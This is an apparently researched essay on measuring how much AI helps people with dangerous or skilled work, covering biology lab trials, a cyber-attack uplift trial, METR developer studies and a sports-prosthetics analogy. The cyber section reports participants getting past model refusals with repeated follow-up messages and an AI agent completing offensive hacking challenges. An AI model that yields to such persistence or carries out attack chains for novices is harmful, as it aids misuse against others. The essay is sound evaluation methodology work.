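| Pistorius on blades | 1.84 | 1.16 m | 5.1 | 10.8 m/s | 49.8 s |
| Weyand and Bundle's adjustment | 1.84 | 1.05 m | 4.3 | 8.3 m/s | 61.7 s |
| Same adjustment, with the other sprinters' force | 2.30 | 1.05 m | 4.3 | 10.4 m/s | 51.5 s |

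The 12-second benefit depends on keeping the force at 1.84. Weyand and Bundle attributed the low force to the blades making speed easier, since a runner who spends longer on the ground needs less force to stay up. Kram and colleagues thought the blades might be stopping Pistorius from pushing harder, and that he had learned to swing his legs quickly to compensate. If so, intact legs would have given him more force as well as a slower swing. With the other sprinters' average force, the benefit falls to under two seconds. This estimate is crude, because changing the force would change the other quantities too, but the benefit depends heavily on an assumption about force that the data could not test.

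Kram and colleagues called the 12-second figure absurd. They asked whether Weyand and Bundle would predict that Michael Johnson, then the world record holder, would run 31 seconds with both legs amputated. They also objected to drawing conclusions from a single athlete. The only other double amputee with published data on energy use ran on the same type of blade and used far more oxygen than Pistorius. Weyand and Bundle replied that Pistorius's swing time was more than three standard deviations below the average for 22 world-class 100-metre sprinters.

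An experiment on single amputees didn't settle the matter either. In *Running-specific prostheses limit ground-force during sprinting* (2010), Grabowski, Kram and others tested six sprinters who each ran with one blade. They concluded that blades limit the force a runner applies to the ground, and found no significant difference in swing time between the two legs. Kram's side took the results to show that a blade is a handicap, while Weyand took them to show that a runner needs two blades to benefit. The similar swing times are weak evidence for either side, because a runner's two legs have to keep the same rhythm.

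The 12-second estimate is hard to believe, but ordinary variation probably doesn't explain Pistorius's leg swing. Weyand and Bundle accepted that the original ban lacked scientific support and that the 2008 ruling was sound given the incomplete evidence the panel had. Weyand said the mechanical data most relevant to the controversy "were not part of the CAS hearing", according to The O&P EDGE's *Pistorius’ Biomechanics Secrets Published* (2022).

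A similar dispute followed over Leeper. Beck and colleagues compared amputees with able-bodied runners on the start, bends, top speed, aerobic speed and endurance, and found no amputee who beat the best able-bodied result on any measure. They concluded that blades were not "unequivocally advantageous". Weyand, Brooks and colleagues (2022), in *Artificially long legs directly enhance long sprint running performance*, objected that by this standard only an amputee who set a world record would count as having an advantage. They preferred whole-race times, and noted that Leeper's best time slowed from 44.38 to 46.79 seconds when he first raced on shorter blades.

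Connick, Beckman and Tweedy (2023), in *Sprinting with bilateral transtibial running-specific prostheses versus biological limbs*, objected instead that the article Beck's team published left out their estimate of the net effect. As expert witnesses for Leeper, the team had added up the parts and estimated a net disadvantage of 1.81 seconds, 1.41 of it from the start, but the panel rejected the estimate. Without a total, a list of parts can't show whether the prostheses give a net advantage, because a runner who is no better than the best rival at any part may still be faster than he would have been on intact legs.

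### From answering questions to doing the work

Tests of whether AI could help people misuse biology range from written questions to planning on paper to hands-on work. Questions are the easiest to mark. A plan requires people to organize their knowledge, but an expert reading it may not notice that it would fail. Hands-on work tests whether people can do the task itself, including the parts that need manual skill, which instructions rarely convey. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) points out that public studies with human participants have mostly involved planning and looking up information.

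The Virology Capabilities Test has 279 questions about fixing problems in laboratory work. Each question lists several statements, and the person or model must pick out every true one. A random guess on a question with four statements would be right one time in 16. Virologists who could use any resource except AI or colleagues scored about 22%. According to a 2025 paper on the test, the leading model outperformed 94% of expert virologists, even in their own specialities.

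That result is impressive, but *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which describes a model released in November, states that the test measures risk-relevant knowledge, not the ability to carry out biological misuse from start to finish. Beam's developers used only the 107 questions that don't need images, on which experts scored 21.1%. Scores on this subset aren't directly comparable with scores on the full test.

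A model's own score also differs from the score of a person using it. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) measured the latter in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, a study by Scale AI, a data and evaluation company, and SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation. They gave eight sets of computer-based tasks to people with little or no experience of complex biology experiments. Time limits ranged from an hour and a half for most multiple-choice questions to 13 hours for a long virology exercise.

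Ten people, mostly without a science background, answered the questions in six of the sets over two months, alternating between working with and without AI. Another 47 people, who had science or engineering backgrounds and could program, did the coding and long-form tasks. Most did one task in one condition, which the researchers assigned at random. The AI group could use several leading models of the time, including OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and, from halfway through, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4. The control group could use ordinary web search without AI-written answers.

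Zhang and colleagues describe the people with AI as 4.16 times more accurate than the controls (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87), but this figure is an odds ratio. Odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, so they grow faster than the success rate. Accuracy was about 5% for the controls and over 17% with AI, which is about three and a half times the controls' rate. The gain varied greatly between tasks.

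| Task set | Novices without AI | Novices with AI | Experts without AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | 5.1% | 27.7% | 22.2% |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 10.4% | 41.3% | 31.0% |
| One of three short coding tasks | 16.7% | 77.8% | not reported |
| Long virology exercise | 58.2% | 53.4% | not reported |

The novices with AI outscored the experts on three of the four sets with expert results. The experts stayed ahead on a test of molecular biology, by 32.5% to 25.3%. On most sets, the best model alone scored higher than the novices with AI, including 49.2% on the molecular biology test, so the novices often didn't get the full benefit of the model. But a model's score alone isn't a reliable upper limit on what a person can do with it. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions from many fields, the novices with AI scored 27.8%, while the best model alone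 scored 21.1%.

The long virology exercise came closest to a complete job and was the only set without a gain, but it is weak evidence on whether gains shrink in longer tasks. The researchers had given every participant the key scientific paper, so much of the searching that AI might have helped with was already done. They also accidentally left a required section out of the instructions, and some models refused to help.

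The evidence for large gains on the question sets also has limits. Ten people is a small sample, however many questions they answer, and some had experience of testing language models, which probably made them better at using AI than most novices. Participants knew which condition they were in, and a few found some of the questions posted online. The researchers could track use of their own AI platform but couldn't rule out use elsewhere, although most people on the written tasks were hourly staff with no bonus for doing well. Still, these problems can't easily explain a fivefold difference on the virology questions. The study is good evidence that the models of 2025 helped novices answer difficult biology questions, but it didn't test whether those novices could do laboratory work.

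The participants' own impressions would have been a poor substitute for marking their answers. People with AI were more accurate, and more confident at every stage, but both groups greatly overestimated how well they did. When people said they were 100% sure, they scored about 45% on average with AI and 35% without.

### How a gain in one step gets lost

Suppose a job has five steps, and failing at any one of them ruins it. Without AI, a novice has a 50% chance of managing the first step, a 10% chance at the second, and an 80% chance at each of the other three. If the steps are independent, we multiply:

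0.5 × 0.1 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 2.6%

Now an AI system raises the first step to 90% and changes nothing else:

0.9 × 0.1 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 4.6%

A test of only the first step finds a gain of 40 percentage points, while a test of the whole task finds a gain of two. In general, the gain on the whole task is the gain on the one step multiplied by the chance of completing all the other steps, which here is about 5%. If a novice could not do the second step at all, the gain on the whole task would be zero.

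The ratio doesn't shrink. Success becomes 1.8 times as likely both in the first step and overall, which matters if many people are trying. But the overall improvement would be hard to detect in a trial. To have an 80% chance of detecting an improvement, researchers would need about 17 people in each group for the first step alone and about 1,300 in each group for the whole job.

A race is different because the times for each part add up. Leeper could lose 1.2 seconds at the start and make some of it up later, whereas a novice who fails at one essential step can't compensate by doing another step well. Most office work is more like the race. If a programmer spends two hours of an eight-hour job writing code and AI halves that time, the whole job takes seven hours, a reduction of 12.5%.

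Real steps are rarely independent, and people can often try again. With ten independent attempts, a novice would get through a step with a 10% chance of success per attempt about 65% of the time, and would almost certainly get through one with a 50% chance even without AI. AI would then mainly save time on the easier step. Researchers therefore have to state what counted as success, how long people had, and how many attempts they could make.

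### The case for measuring parts

Applied strictly, the Pistorius ruling would mean measuring only the whole job. For dangerous capabilities, this could give a warning too late. Suppose a later model also raises the 10% step in the example to 50%. The chance of completing the job then rises from 4.6% to 23%, nine times its level at the start of the example. A researcher who had measured only completed jobs would have seen almost no change before then. Measuring each step would have shown that a single step was holding the rate down.

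Partial results also keep information that a pass-or-fail outcome discards. Hong and colleagues found no significant difference in how many novices completed the core work in their laboratory trial. They also tracked each participant's progress through intermediate steps because, they argue, people who get further are more likely to finish eventually. This assumption is reasonable, but if everyone gets stuck at the same late step, reaching it sooner may not help.

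The other argument for measuring parts of a task is that it is faster and easier. A developer can put a set of questions to every new model in an afternoon, without recruiting anyone. A study with people takes months, and the models change in the meantime. Claude Opus 4 came out halfway through Zhang and colleagues' data collection, and by the time they published in February 2026, the models they had tested were far from new.

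However, once models outscore nearly all the experts on a cheap question-and-answer test, a still higher score does little to show whether a novice could do the work, especially if the main obstacle is manual skill. Component scores are most useful when someone has already watched people attempt the whole job without AI and seen where they fail. A rising score is a good reason to pay for a full trial if it is on one of those steps rather than on a step that novices already manage.

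The net-advantage test is a reason to use completion of the whole job as the endpoint in a full trial, and to record progress through each step as well. The researchers should list the steps before they see any results. If they test 20 independent steps at the usual 5% significance level and the AI system has no effect on any of them, there is a 64% chance that at least one will appear to show an effect.

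## Running a trial with a control group

Hong and colleagues ran one of the few trials whose endpoint is a whole piece of practical work. They ran it for Active Site, a research nonprofit in Cambridge, Massachusetts, between 26 June and 22 August 2025, to test whether AI helps people with almost no laboratory experience do the hands-on work involved in making a virus. The 153 participants worked alone on five tasks with low-risk materials, in 39 four-hour sessions. About half could use only the internet, and the rest could also use the leading AI models of the time. The instructions gave a goal for each task but no method, and participants could try as often as they liked.

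The team was careful, but people still disagree about what its result means. Much of the disagreement comes from choices that anyone running an uplift trial has to make.

### Finding participants

The team advertised at universities around Boston, on social media, on recruitment platforms and at community events. Volunteers had to be adults with no more than two weeks of hands-on experience in the main techniques. They received an hourly wage, and a bonus if they stayed to the end. The study took 20 hours a week all summer, so it is not surprising that 81% of them were undergraduates. Half came from biological sciences and about a third from other sciences or engineering.

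A paid student may give up sooner than an attacker with a cause, but a science student in Boston probably learns laboratory work faster than most novices. The team also supplied a working laboratory and materials, which an attacker would have to obtain. Because these conditions applied to both groups, it is hard to say whether they made the uplift look larger or smaller than it would be for a real attacker.

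The same problem arises in less dangerous fields. One researcher whom Paskov and colleagues interviewed studied legal work with law students because practising lawyers cost too much. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends that researchers define their population by both subject knowledge and skill with AI, and compare the participants they recruited with the population they wanted to study. This stops readers from taking "novice" to mean any member of the public, though the participants are still students rather than attackers or lawyers.

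Researchers have to keep participants as well as recruit them. Hong and colleagues counted 25 of the 153 participants as not completing the work because they left early or missed too many sessions. Thirteen were in the AI group and 12 in the control group. If one group had lost many more people than the other, perhaps because the control group got bored, the people remaining in the two groups would no longer have been comparable.

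### Assigning people to groups

An independent statistician randomly assigned people to the two groups, using random numbers that a US government agency publishes. The statistician registered in advance which numbers to use, so nobody could repeat the draw until it gave a convenient result. The statistician drew separately for the morning and afternoon sessions so that there would be enough bench space, and put 77 people in the AI group and 76 in the control group.

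Even proper random assignment can produce uneven groups. Twelve people in the AI group had a bachelor's degree as their highest qualification, compared with three in the control group. This difference can't easily explain why the AI group didn't do better overall, since more education should have helped it, but it might have contributed a little to its lead on some tasks.

For trials with fewer than 500 people, *Principles and Guidelines* recommends sorting participants by AI skill and subject knowledge, then randomising in small blocks. For example, two people chosen at random from each block of four similar participants get AI. *Beyond Automation* (2026), a study of people who test computer security by attacking systems with permission, went further by matching 40 participants in pairs and randomly choosing which member of each pair could use AI.

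Skill with AI can change the result a good deal. One researcher told Paskov and colleagues that a person who has never used generative AI would probably gain little from it, but might succeed after six months of learning. If most of the skilled users are assigned by chance to the control group, where they can't use that skill, the trial will understate the uplift. If nobody in the trial is skilled, the comparison is fair but shows only what beginners can do with AI.

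Hong and colleagues gave all 153 people the same four-hour course in using language models before randomly assigning them to groups. That may not have been enough training, since 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image, even though the models could look at a photograph of a failing experiment and suggest what was wrong. Total use over the eight weeks ranged from almost nothing to 1.4 million tokens (word fragments). Heavier users did not do significantly better at growing cells, but the estimate is too imprecise to rule out an effect.

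The researchers Paskov and colleagues interviewed had tried or suggested several other remedies, including admitting only applicants who pass a test of their skill with AI, and adjusting for skill in the analysis. Admitting only skilled users makes the results more representative of determined attackers but less representative of the general public. Adjusting for skill doesn't require excluding anyone, but it works only if the researchers measured skill before the trial, because the AI group will improve with practice during it.

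### What each group could use

The control group could use search engines, textbooks, scientific papers and videos. Active Site's laptops and network blocked AI tools, including the AI answers in search results. Participants could read forums but not post on them, and they could not use email or messaging apps, because someone might have helped them. The control group therefore represented novices who have the internet but no AI and no one to ask for help.

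The AI group had all of this plus models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and could switch between them freely. This is realistic, but it means that a developer could not use the result to say how much its own product helped.

The models also changed during the trial. OpenAI's GPT-5 became available to participants after six weeks, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 in the final week. Everyone in the AI group got each model at the same time, so the comparison with the control group stayed fair. But Hong and colleagues measured the effect of access to a changing set of models over one summer. It is worse when participants in the same trial use different versions without anyone noticing, because researchers then can't say what they tested.

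*Principles and Guidelines* recommends pinning the model, which means fixing its exact version for the whole study. *Beyond Automation* did this by allowing participants only one numbered version of a coding tool with one underlying model. Researchers can pin an open-weight model themselves, but for a hosted model they need the developer to promise not to change it, and several of the people Paskov and colleagues spoke to wanted such promises. Pinning seems clearly right for a study that lasts a few days, but less clearly so over several months, because participants would finish on a model that people outside the study had stopped using. Readers of a longer study need at least a log of which version produced each answer.

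Researchers also have to decide whether to leave the model's safeguards on. Active Site's participants used models without safety classifiers, the filters that screen out dangerous requests and answers. This is the right choice for a developer deciding whether a model needs safeguards, since testing it with them on would assume that they work. Researchers estimating the risk from the public version of a product should leave them on. A trial could measure both by adding a third group, but it would need more participants. Another option is to choose a model that rarely refuses. *Beyond Automation* chose its model partly because the model could support authorised security work without frequent interruptions, so the results may not apply to stricter models.

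### Control participants who use AI anyway

People in the control group of a drug trial usually can't get the drug, but in an AI trial they can often get the treatment free on their phones. One researcher told Paskov and colleagues to expect much more cheating for this reason, especially when the control group has only the internet.

Contamination of this kind makes the uplift look smaller. If a fraction c of the control group secretly uses AI and benefits as much as the AI group does, then

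measured uplift = (1 − c) × true uplift

If 30% of the control group cheats, a true uplift of 20 percentage points shows up as 14. The researchers would also need about twice as many participants to detect it, because the required sample grows with 1 ÷ (1 − c)², where c is the share of the control group that cheats.

In exit surveys, four of Active Site's 76 control participants admitted to occasionally using AI. Excluding them changed none of the conclusions. The true number may be higher, since the team could control the laboratory's devices but not what participants did at home for the other 20 hours of the day. But cheating would have had to be very common to hide a large effect, and participants who used AI at home would still have had to remember its advice and carry it out in the laboratory.

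Paskov and colleagues collected remedies for cheating, including monitoring, locked-down laptops, and an amnesty after the study that lets participants confess without losing their pay. Several researchers thought giving participants a reason to comply mattered more than trying to catch them. Paying the control group for attendance, for example, avoids the temptation to cheat that comes with a bonus for finishing a task.

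Some of the researchers also suggested removing people who break the rules. This is risky because they may be the most ambitious participants or the ones who are struggling most, and without them the control group is no longer a random sample. *Principles and Guidelines* recommends keeping everyone in the main analysis, in their randomly assigned group, and using compliance data only for a second estimate. Hong and colleagues did the same.

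AI can also reach the control group indirectly, when someone in the AI group passes on a useful tip. Active Site kept the two groups in separate rooms. In a school or an office, where people talk all day, researchers can assign whole classes or teams to one condition instead. This reduces leakage, but people on the same team resemble one another, so ten teams of ten give a less precise estimate than 100 people assigned separately.

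### Who knows which group people are in

The people judging participants' work can do so without knowing who had a chatbot, even though the participants themselves always know. At Active Site, participants submitted samples under a random code. Two coordinators collected the samples and mixed those from the two groups before passing them on. The coordinators had no part in designing the study, judging samples or analysing data. Everyone else on the staff, including the lead investigators and the statistician, worked without knowing who had used AI.

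Blind assessment is easier when instruments can count cells than when people have to mark essays or legal briefs, because a marker may recognise a chatbot's style and reward or punish it. *Principles and Guidelines* recommends removing identifying data, shuffling the order, and checking that independent markers agree, but these steps don't disguise the writing style.

Participants' expectations are harder to deal with. People who get AI may try harder because they expect to succeed, or check their work less because they trust the model. People who don't get it may feel cheated and give up. Paskov and colleagues point out that researchers can treat these effects either as a distortion or as part of what AI does to people in real life. For a firm deciding whether to buy licences, they are mostly part of the real-life effect, at least once the novelty has worn off. They are a bigger problem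 when comparing two models, because a famous name might raise performance by itself.

Active Site's surveys show that expectations can change during a trial. Between the second and eighth weeks, the control group became more convinced that AI would have helped them, while the group with AI became less convinced that it was helping. Both groups reported similar effort and frustration throughout, which suggests that the control group hadn't simply become discouraged. *Principles and Guidelines* also suggests giving the control group an identical interface with the AI features disabled, so that the benefits of a better screen layout aren't attributed to the AI. It suggests offering them the AI afterwards for ethical reasons, but this might also make them less resentful.

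### What the Active Site trial found

Before the trial began, Hong and colleagues registered its endpoint, which was completing all three core tasks: growing human cells, assembling DNA, and producing a harmless virus. The planners expected about 19% of the control group and 40% of the AI group to succeed, and chose the size of the trial accordingly. Five of the 76 control participants (6.6%) and four of the 77 with AI (5.2%) completed all three. Two more successes in the AI group would have put it ahead. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio between the two rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the result is consistent with a substantial effect in either direction.

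The results for the separate tasks, as Active Site summarised them, look a little better for AI.

| Task | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring small volumes of liquid | 78% | 82% |
| Growing cells (core) | 55% | 69% |
| Assembling DNA (core) | 18% | 16% |
| Producing a harmless virus (core) | 12% | 18% |
| Measuring RNA | 7% | 10% |

None of these differences was statistically significant. Cell growing came closest, with a P value of 0.059. If AI made no difference, chance would produce a gap at least this large in AI's favour about 6% of the time. Participants with AI also succeeded at growing cells about six days earlier on average. Among the 128 people who attended nearly every session, 80% of those with AI and 63% of those without succeeded at this task, and the P value fell to 0.025.

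There are good reasons not to rely on that last figure. It excludes people based on what they did after random assignment, and it is one of several comparisons, for which the team made no correction. *Principles and Guidelines* suggests a significance threshold of 0.005 for new claims about AI's effects, instead of the usual 0.05. By that standard, the evidence on cell culture is only suggestive, though the threshold seems strict for safety research, where missing a real danger can do more harm than raising a false alarm.

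The team also divided the last four tasks into 22 smaller steps. For 21 of them, a larger share of the AI group than of the control group completed the step. This is weaker evidence than 21 separate results would be, because the steps are cumulative. Someone who gets to the fifth step of a task has passed the first four, so a few extra people starting a task can put the AI group ahead at every step. Under a statistical model that took account of this, the probability that AI helped people get further was between 81% and 96%, depending on the task. AI probably helped people get started and make progress, even though hardly anyone finished.

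On the second day, the team relaxed the requirement for moving on from the first task because so few people were meeting it. After the trial, it cut the amount of virus needed for success to a fifth of the original target, because it had supplied too little material for that target to be reasonable. It also replaced the planned statistical test with one better suited to small numbers. The team made these changes before it learned who was in which group, so it could not have chosen them to favour either one, which would normally be a concern.

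*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak, Admans and colleagues, 2026) later re-examined the AI group's chat transcripts and laboratory notebooks for the DNA task and found a problem with one of the intermediate measures. The original analysis recorded that 56 of the 60 people who requested materials had requested the right ones. But many of them had also requested several extra items, and then used the wrong ones. Only 29 began their final attempt with a plan that could have worked, and 12 succeeded.

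If 56 people had a workable plan, about 21% of them managed the practical part, but if only 29 had one, 41% did. The 29 were probably more capable than average, so we shouldn't assume that the others would have done as well with a better plan. Still, the reanalysis weakens a popular explanation of the result, that novices lacked manual skills no chatbot could teach. Part of the trouble was that the models gave bad advice on a step that people could have done entirely on a computer.

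### A pilot with ten people

Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, ran a much smaller study at Los Alamos National Laboratory, a US government research centre. Ten employees with no experience of this kind of laboratory work tried a three-day procedure that makes bacteria produce a harmless protein. The researchers randomly assigned five of them to use the internet alone and five to use the internet plus OpenAI's o1 model.

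On the first attempt, three of the five people with AI completed all three days, compared with one of the five without. If AI made no difference, a gap at least this large in its favour would occur by chance about a quarter of the time. After a second attempt, four people with AI and three without had completed all three days. But the researchers had defined success as detecting the protein in the final sample, which only three people with AI and two without achieved. With groups this small, choosing one reasonable definition of success over another can remove most of the apparent effect.

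The design also made the comparison less clear. When participants got stuck, an expert offered them brief help so that researchers could observe them in the later stages. This gave the control group expert help that a lone novice wouldn't have.

Romero-Severson and colleagues argue that uplift studies shouldn't aim for statistical significance, because people and circumstances vary too much, and that detailed observation is more useful. They did learn things that a success rate would have hidden. In an earlier version of the study, a model that could talk and see through a camera kept telling people to press a red button on equipment that didn't have one. Watching ten people is a good way to find problems like that and to improve the design of a larger trial, but a developer can't use it to determine whether a model has passed a threshold.

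They also recommend choosing a task that almost nobody in the control group can finish, because otherwise AI has little room to help. The Active Site trial shows the risk in this advice. If almost nobody finishes the task with AI either, researchers learn very little from the trial about the whole job. They need a task that is nearly impossible without AI and reasonably achievable with it, and they can't know in advance whether they have found one. Hong and colleagues consulted experts and ran pilot tests, but still overestimated how many people would succeed at the DNA and virus tasks and underestimated how many would grow cells. They suggest larger pilots or longer trials.

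### A trial of hacking skills

Cyberattacks are easier to study than laboratory work because a researcher can build a practice network and reset it for each participant. In *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks*, Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues (2026) report a trial that RAND ran for the UK's AI Security Institute between September 2025 and January 2026. The 157 participants, who ranged from novices to people with technical backgrounds, attempted three simulated attacks, each made up of a chain of challenges. Half of the participants could use leading chatbots.

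Most differences in how often participants completed a whole attack were not statistically significant. Almost nobody finished the harder attacks, with or without AI. On the easiest, AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points among novices and by 5 points among technical participants. Novices gained most on the first questions in each chain. The researchers interpret this as AI helping them get started, through some mixture of basic knowledge and motivation. In the Active Site result, AI also seemed to help people make progress more than it helped them finish.

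Novices who completed a challenge did so 2.2 times faster with AI, and technical participants 1.4 times faster. These figures are weaker evidence than they appear, because they also fell short of statistical significance and because they compare only the people who finished. AI may have changed who finished. If it helped some slower novices complete a challenge they would otherwise have failed, the speed-up for any given novice could be larger than 2.2 times.

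This trial left the models' safeguards on. Half of the people with AI had a request refused, and 40% of those needed three or more follow-up messages to get around the refusal. The safeguards are therefore part of the reason the uplift was small, and we can't tell how much larger it would have been without them.

Practice networks also have no staff watching for intruders, so success on one doesn't guarantee success against a real company. One researcher who was planning a cyber study told Paskov and colleagues in an interview, "if it's not realistic, then who cares about the uplift that's given?" A trial can also miss uplift, because it tests only one or a few ways of attacking and AI may help with others.

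### Novices or trained people

Most of these studies recruited novices, which is a reasonable choice. Some capability thresholds, including OpenAI's in biology, are about novices. Novices also far outnumber experts, so even a small rise in each one's chance of success could mean many more attackers. They are easier to recruit, and they usually fail without help, which leaves plenty of room for improvement. The cyber trial gives some support for recruiting novices, since they appeared to gain more than the technical participants.

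One reason to test trained people is that AI systems are sometimes wrong. Hong and colleagues suggest that experts can spot a bad answer and ask a better question, whereas novices may not know what to ask. They mention studies in which AI sped up the work of trained researchers. The reanalysis of the DNA task fits this explanation well, because many novices followed bad advice in the laboratory. Some of the most serious threats also involve experts. A member of the trial team, writing for METR, noted that the trial directly addressed only one danger, a novice learning laboratory tasks, and called for pilots of expert studies to begin now.

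Studies with experts will be harder to run because experts are scarce and expensive. They can often complete standard tasks without AI, so researchers need to set them new problems, and success is hard to define for something nobody has done before. Research into whether AI helps experts design something dangerous also needs much closer supervision than a trial with harmless materials.

People making this argument sometimes confuse inexperience in biology with inexperience in using AI. Someone who knows nothing about biology can still be very good at getting help from AI, and an attacker with months to prepare might well develop that skill. Active Site's participants were new to the laboratory and had only a short course in using the models. The novice described in OpenAI's threshold already has some relevant technical background, and is arguably more capable than many of the trial's participants.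 Both differences suggest that the trial may have underestimated how much AI could help the novices its readers were worried about.

The choice of participants should depend on the danger in question. For a threshold about novices, the best participants would be people with a little technical background, no specialist training, and several weeks of practice with AI on unrelated problems. A null result for them would be weak evidence about trained people, who need a separate trial. Researchers could put both populations into one trial and compare their gains, but *Principles and Guidelines* warns that testing for a difference between groups' gains takes about four times as many participants as testing for an overall effect. For a trial of Active Site's size, that would mean around 600 people.

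### Results about models that nobody uses any more

The Active Site trial cost $1.9 million, or about $12,400 per participant, and took four people more than a year, according to the team member's essay for METR. The team member argues that finding skilled staff is a bigger obstacle than money, noting that a leading set of biology test questions can cost as much to build. Four new frontier models came out during the trial, and the paper appeared in February 2026, six months after the last session. Rodriguez and colleagues found that newer models later that year no longer made several of the mistakes that had held participants back.

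The cyber trial's result went out of date even faster, and was already obsolete when RAND published it on 28 May 2026. Four weeks later, *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) reported that Claude Code, an Anthropic tool that can run commands on a computer by itself, had solved each of the same challenges in under an hour, for less than $20 in total. It was given simple instructions that required no knowledge of security. The paper describes this as the state of AI in April. Digital Journal's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) reports that two models have since completed a test simulating the network of a company that produces sensitive research.

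The follow-up had no control group and hardly any human involvement, so it was not an uplift trial. But if an AI agent can do the whole job from a simple request, a novice only needs to install it and ask. The earlier trial had measured how well people work with a chatbot that gives advice, and by the time the results came out, giving advice was no longer the main way AI could help an attacker.

If a trial finds a large uplift, later models will probably provide at least as much, unless developers strengthen their safeguards. But a finding of little or no uplift may not hold for the next model. A developer who cites the Active Site result as evidence about a model released in late 2026 is relying on its most outdated part. The control group's results should remain useful for longer, until people's habits or the internet change too much. Before the trial, experts disagreed about how much novices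 could do with the internet alone, and we now have an estimate for a group of Boston students.

Developers usually have only days or a few weeks between finishing a model and deciding when to release it, so they can't run an eight-week trial each time. The essay for METR proposes running trials perhaps twice a year, each covering several models, to check whether the quick automated tests used for every release still predict what people can do. Adding another model to a trial is fairly cheap once the participants are in place. Romero-Severson and colleagues similarly propose using a few large studies to find out exactly where AI helps, then building automated tests of those points.

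Both proposals accept that a dangerous model might be in use for some months before a trial reveals the problem. As the essay says, this is tolerable only if the developer can tighten the safeguards afterwards, so it is not tolerable for open-weight models. The automated tests may also stop predicting human performance when people start using AI in a new way, as the move from chatbots to agents shows.

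Companies could get some evidence more cheaply by choosing at random who gets a new tool first and using the people still waiting as a control group. One researcher told Paskov and colleagues that firms often introduce new tools in stages anyway. This method suits productivity research much better than research on misuse, where the people of interest won't be taking part in a company's survey.

A trial can also compare people using a new model with people using an older one. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) randomly assigned participants to Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6 and gave them eight hours to make a program run faster. People with the newer model needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. This design makes recruitment easier because nobody has to work without AI, but it can't show how much either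 model helps compared with no AI.

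## When people will not work without AI

Participants in the laboratory and hacking trials did tasks that researchers had set, so they gave up little by working without AI. Software developers who use AI all day give up more, and some now refuse to work without it. In February, METR (2026) reported that it could not trust the results of its latest trial with programmers, mainly because of such refusals. METR had finished a similar trial only eight months earlier without much trouble.

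### The 2025 trial

The earlier trial is now mostly of historical interest, but its design explains what went wrong later. For *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) recruited 16 developers who had contributed to their large open-source projects for an average of five years. Each developer listed bugs and features they wanted to work on anyway, and predicted how long each would take with and without AI. The researchers then tossed a simulated coin for each task to decide whether the developer could use AI.

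On tasks randomly assigned to allow AI, developers could use any tools they liked. Most chose Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, running Anthropic's Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. On the other tasks, they could use ordinary search engines but no generative AI. METR paid them $150 an hour.

Randomising tasks instead of people meant that every developer worked under both conditions, so differences in talent mattered much less than they would have if eight people had used AI and eight had not. Fixing the list of tasks before the coin toss meant that a developer with AI could not appear to get more done by splitting one job into three.

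Across 246 tasks averaging two hours each, developers took 19% longer when they could use AI, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%. The raw averages differed by 34%, but the developers' predictions suggested that the tasks where AI was allowed happened to be slightly harder, so the researchers adjusted for this.

The developers had expected AI to reduce their time by 24%. After finishing, they still believed it had saved them 20% of their time. Outside experts were no more accurate. Economists predicted a saving of 39%, and machine-learning researchers predicted 38%.

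Screen recordings give some idea of how developers could be so wrong about AI's effect on their speed. With AI, they spent less of their time writing code and looking things up, and more of it writing prompts, waiting and checking the output. Some said that working this way took less effort, which is easy to mistake for taking less time. Their predictions of how long each task would take had a correlation of about 0.6 with the actual times, so they could tell a long task from a short one, but they misjudged how AI would change the time it took.

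The setting explains more of the slowdown than cheating does. The developers knew their code extremely well, the projects were big and old, and the models of early 2025 often produced code that needed heavy correction. Becker and colleagues warned readers not to assume the same slowdown on new or unfamiliar projects. Cheating probably doesn't explain the result, since the researchers found only three cases in 54 recordings. They also noted that developers who relied heavily on AI might have been less willing to take part. At the time, this was one of 21 possible influences they listed.

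### The follow-up

METR began the second trial in August 2025 with newer AI tools and 57 developers. Ten had taken part in the first trial, and the other 47 came from a wider range of projects, including smaller and newer ones. Together they supplied more than 800 tasks.

| | Change in task time with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| First trial, 16 developers | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Follow-up, 10 returning developers | −18% | −38% to +9% |
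| Follow-up, 47 new developers | −4% | −15% to +9% |

A negative figure means that developers finished sooner with AI. Taking 18% less time is the same as working about 1.22 times as fast.

The first two rows give little basis for a before-and-after comparison. Both of the new intervals include zero, and METR called the data "only very weak evidence" for how much the effect had changed, though after talking to participants it thought AI was probably speeding developers up more than it had a year before. Bowley (2026), in *METR's developer productivity research*, complains of posts that present the −18% as proof of an 18% productivity boost, which METR did not claim.

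### Four places where people and tasks go missing

Selection began at recruitment. More developers than before told METR that they wouldn't want to do half their work without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made the problem worse. Suppose a developer believes each hour without AI costs them $200 worth of progress. If half of their hours in the trial are without AI, they expect to lose an average of $100 an hour, so they would accept $150 but turn down $50. A colleague who expects to lose an average of $40 an hour would accept either. Cutting the pay therefore removes the people who expect the most from AI, even if nobody's opinion of AI has changed.

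The developers who joined then chose which tasks to submit. When METR asked, 30% to 50% of developers said they had withheld some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One said they avoided tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 hours without it. Nobody knows what share of their tasks developers withheld.

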